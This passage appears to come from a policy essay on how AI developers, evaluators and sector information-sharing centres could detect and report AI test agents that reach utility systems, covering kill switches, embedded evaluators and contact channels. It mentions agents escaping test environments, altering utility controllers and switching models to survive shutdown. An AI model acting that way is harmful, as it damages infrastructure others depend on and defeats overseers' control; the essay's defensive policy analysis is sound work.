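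Congress could settle the question with a short definition. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee, for example, defines AI security risks to include a loss of operational control over critical infrastructure during testing.

Supporters of a kill switch have a good technical argument for using one on test agents. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND says in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping an AI in one building or data centre can be as easy as pulling a plug. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor, warns that the software around a model can switch to another company's model if the first one stops. This is a bigger problem with criminals' agents than with a developer's own test, where the developer usually controls both the software and the model.

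Shutting down a widely used model could itself disrupt essential services. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that work which depends on the model could stop overnight. Senator Rand Paul made a similar point when he blocked a separate kill-switch bill on 16 September, asking whether doctors would have to build a switch into software that analyses prescriptions (Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)). The Kill Switch Act would require officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules. Stopping only the test run would be safer still, because no hospital depends on it. In the waterworks example, a switch would have helped on day 0 if somebody had been watching, but not on day 40, when the run had already ended.

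Outside evaluators embedded in AI companies could shorten the wait before a utility is told that a test has gone wrong. Anthropic has committed to having third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An outsider who could read the logs every day might notice a strange connection and would have less reason than the developer to keep quiet. But outside firms can also make mistakes, as when Anthropic's internet connection stayed open in Irregular's environment. Evaluators would help a utility most if their contract let them warn it without asking the developer first.

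### Who reads the warning?

A warning is useful only if somebody receives it and knows what to do. Even a national agency, Services Australia, took more than a day to find OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal. A waterworks with two employees may have only a billing email address that nobody checks at the weekend. Some small hospitals probably have no IT staff on duty at night.

About 80% of American water systems lack basic cybersecurity, according to CyberScoop. The EPA tried to strengthen its oversight in 2023 but withdrew the policy after industry opposition and legal challenges. A Senate bill would provide $600 million a year for water cybersecurity. Split equally among roughly 50,000 systems, that would be $12,000 each a year, too little to hire anyone. The money would do more good if it paid for a team that many small utilities shared and that could take calls and visit sites.

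Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) already do part of this work by collecting reports from a sector and sending out warnings, so that one utility can learn from an attack on another. Water, electricity and health care each have one. WaterISAC, the water sector's centre, published *CISA and Partners Release Guidance for Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (Snow, 2026), which passed on government advice about AI agents and noted what it meant for utilities. WaterISAC also takes incident reports through its website, but some of its alerts are only for members.

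AI developers appear to have no dedicated channel for telling these centres that one of their agents has entered a utility. A developer could use the ordinary incident page or phone line, or CISA's reporting portal, which accepts voluntary reports. But an ISAC may not know who runs a small waterworks that isn't a member, and its internet address may identify only the phone company that supplies its modem.

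Developers could arrange a contact at each centre before testing starts and agree how to find the owner of an unknown device. If an agent has changed a working controller, they should phone the utility rather than rely on email. The operator needs to know which device the agent reached, when, what it changed and how to change it back.
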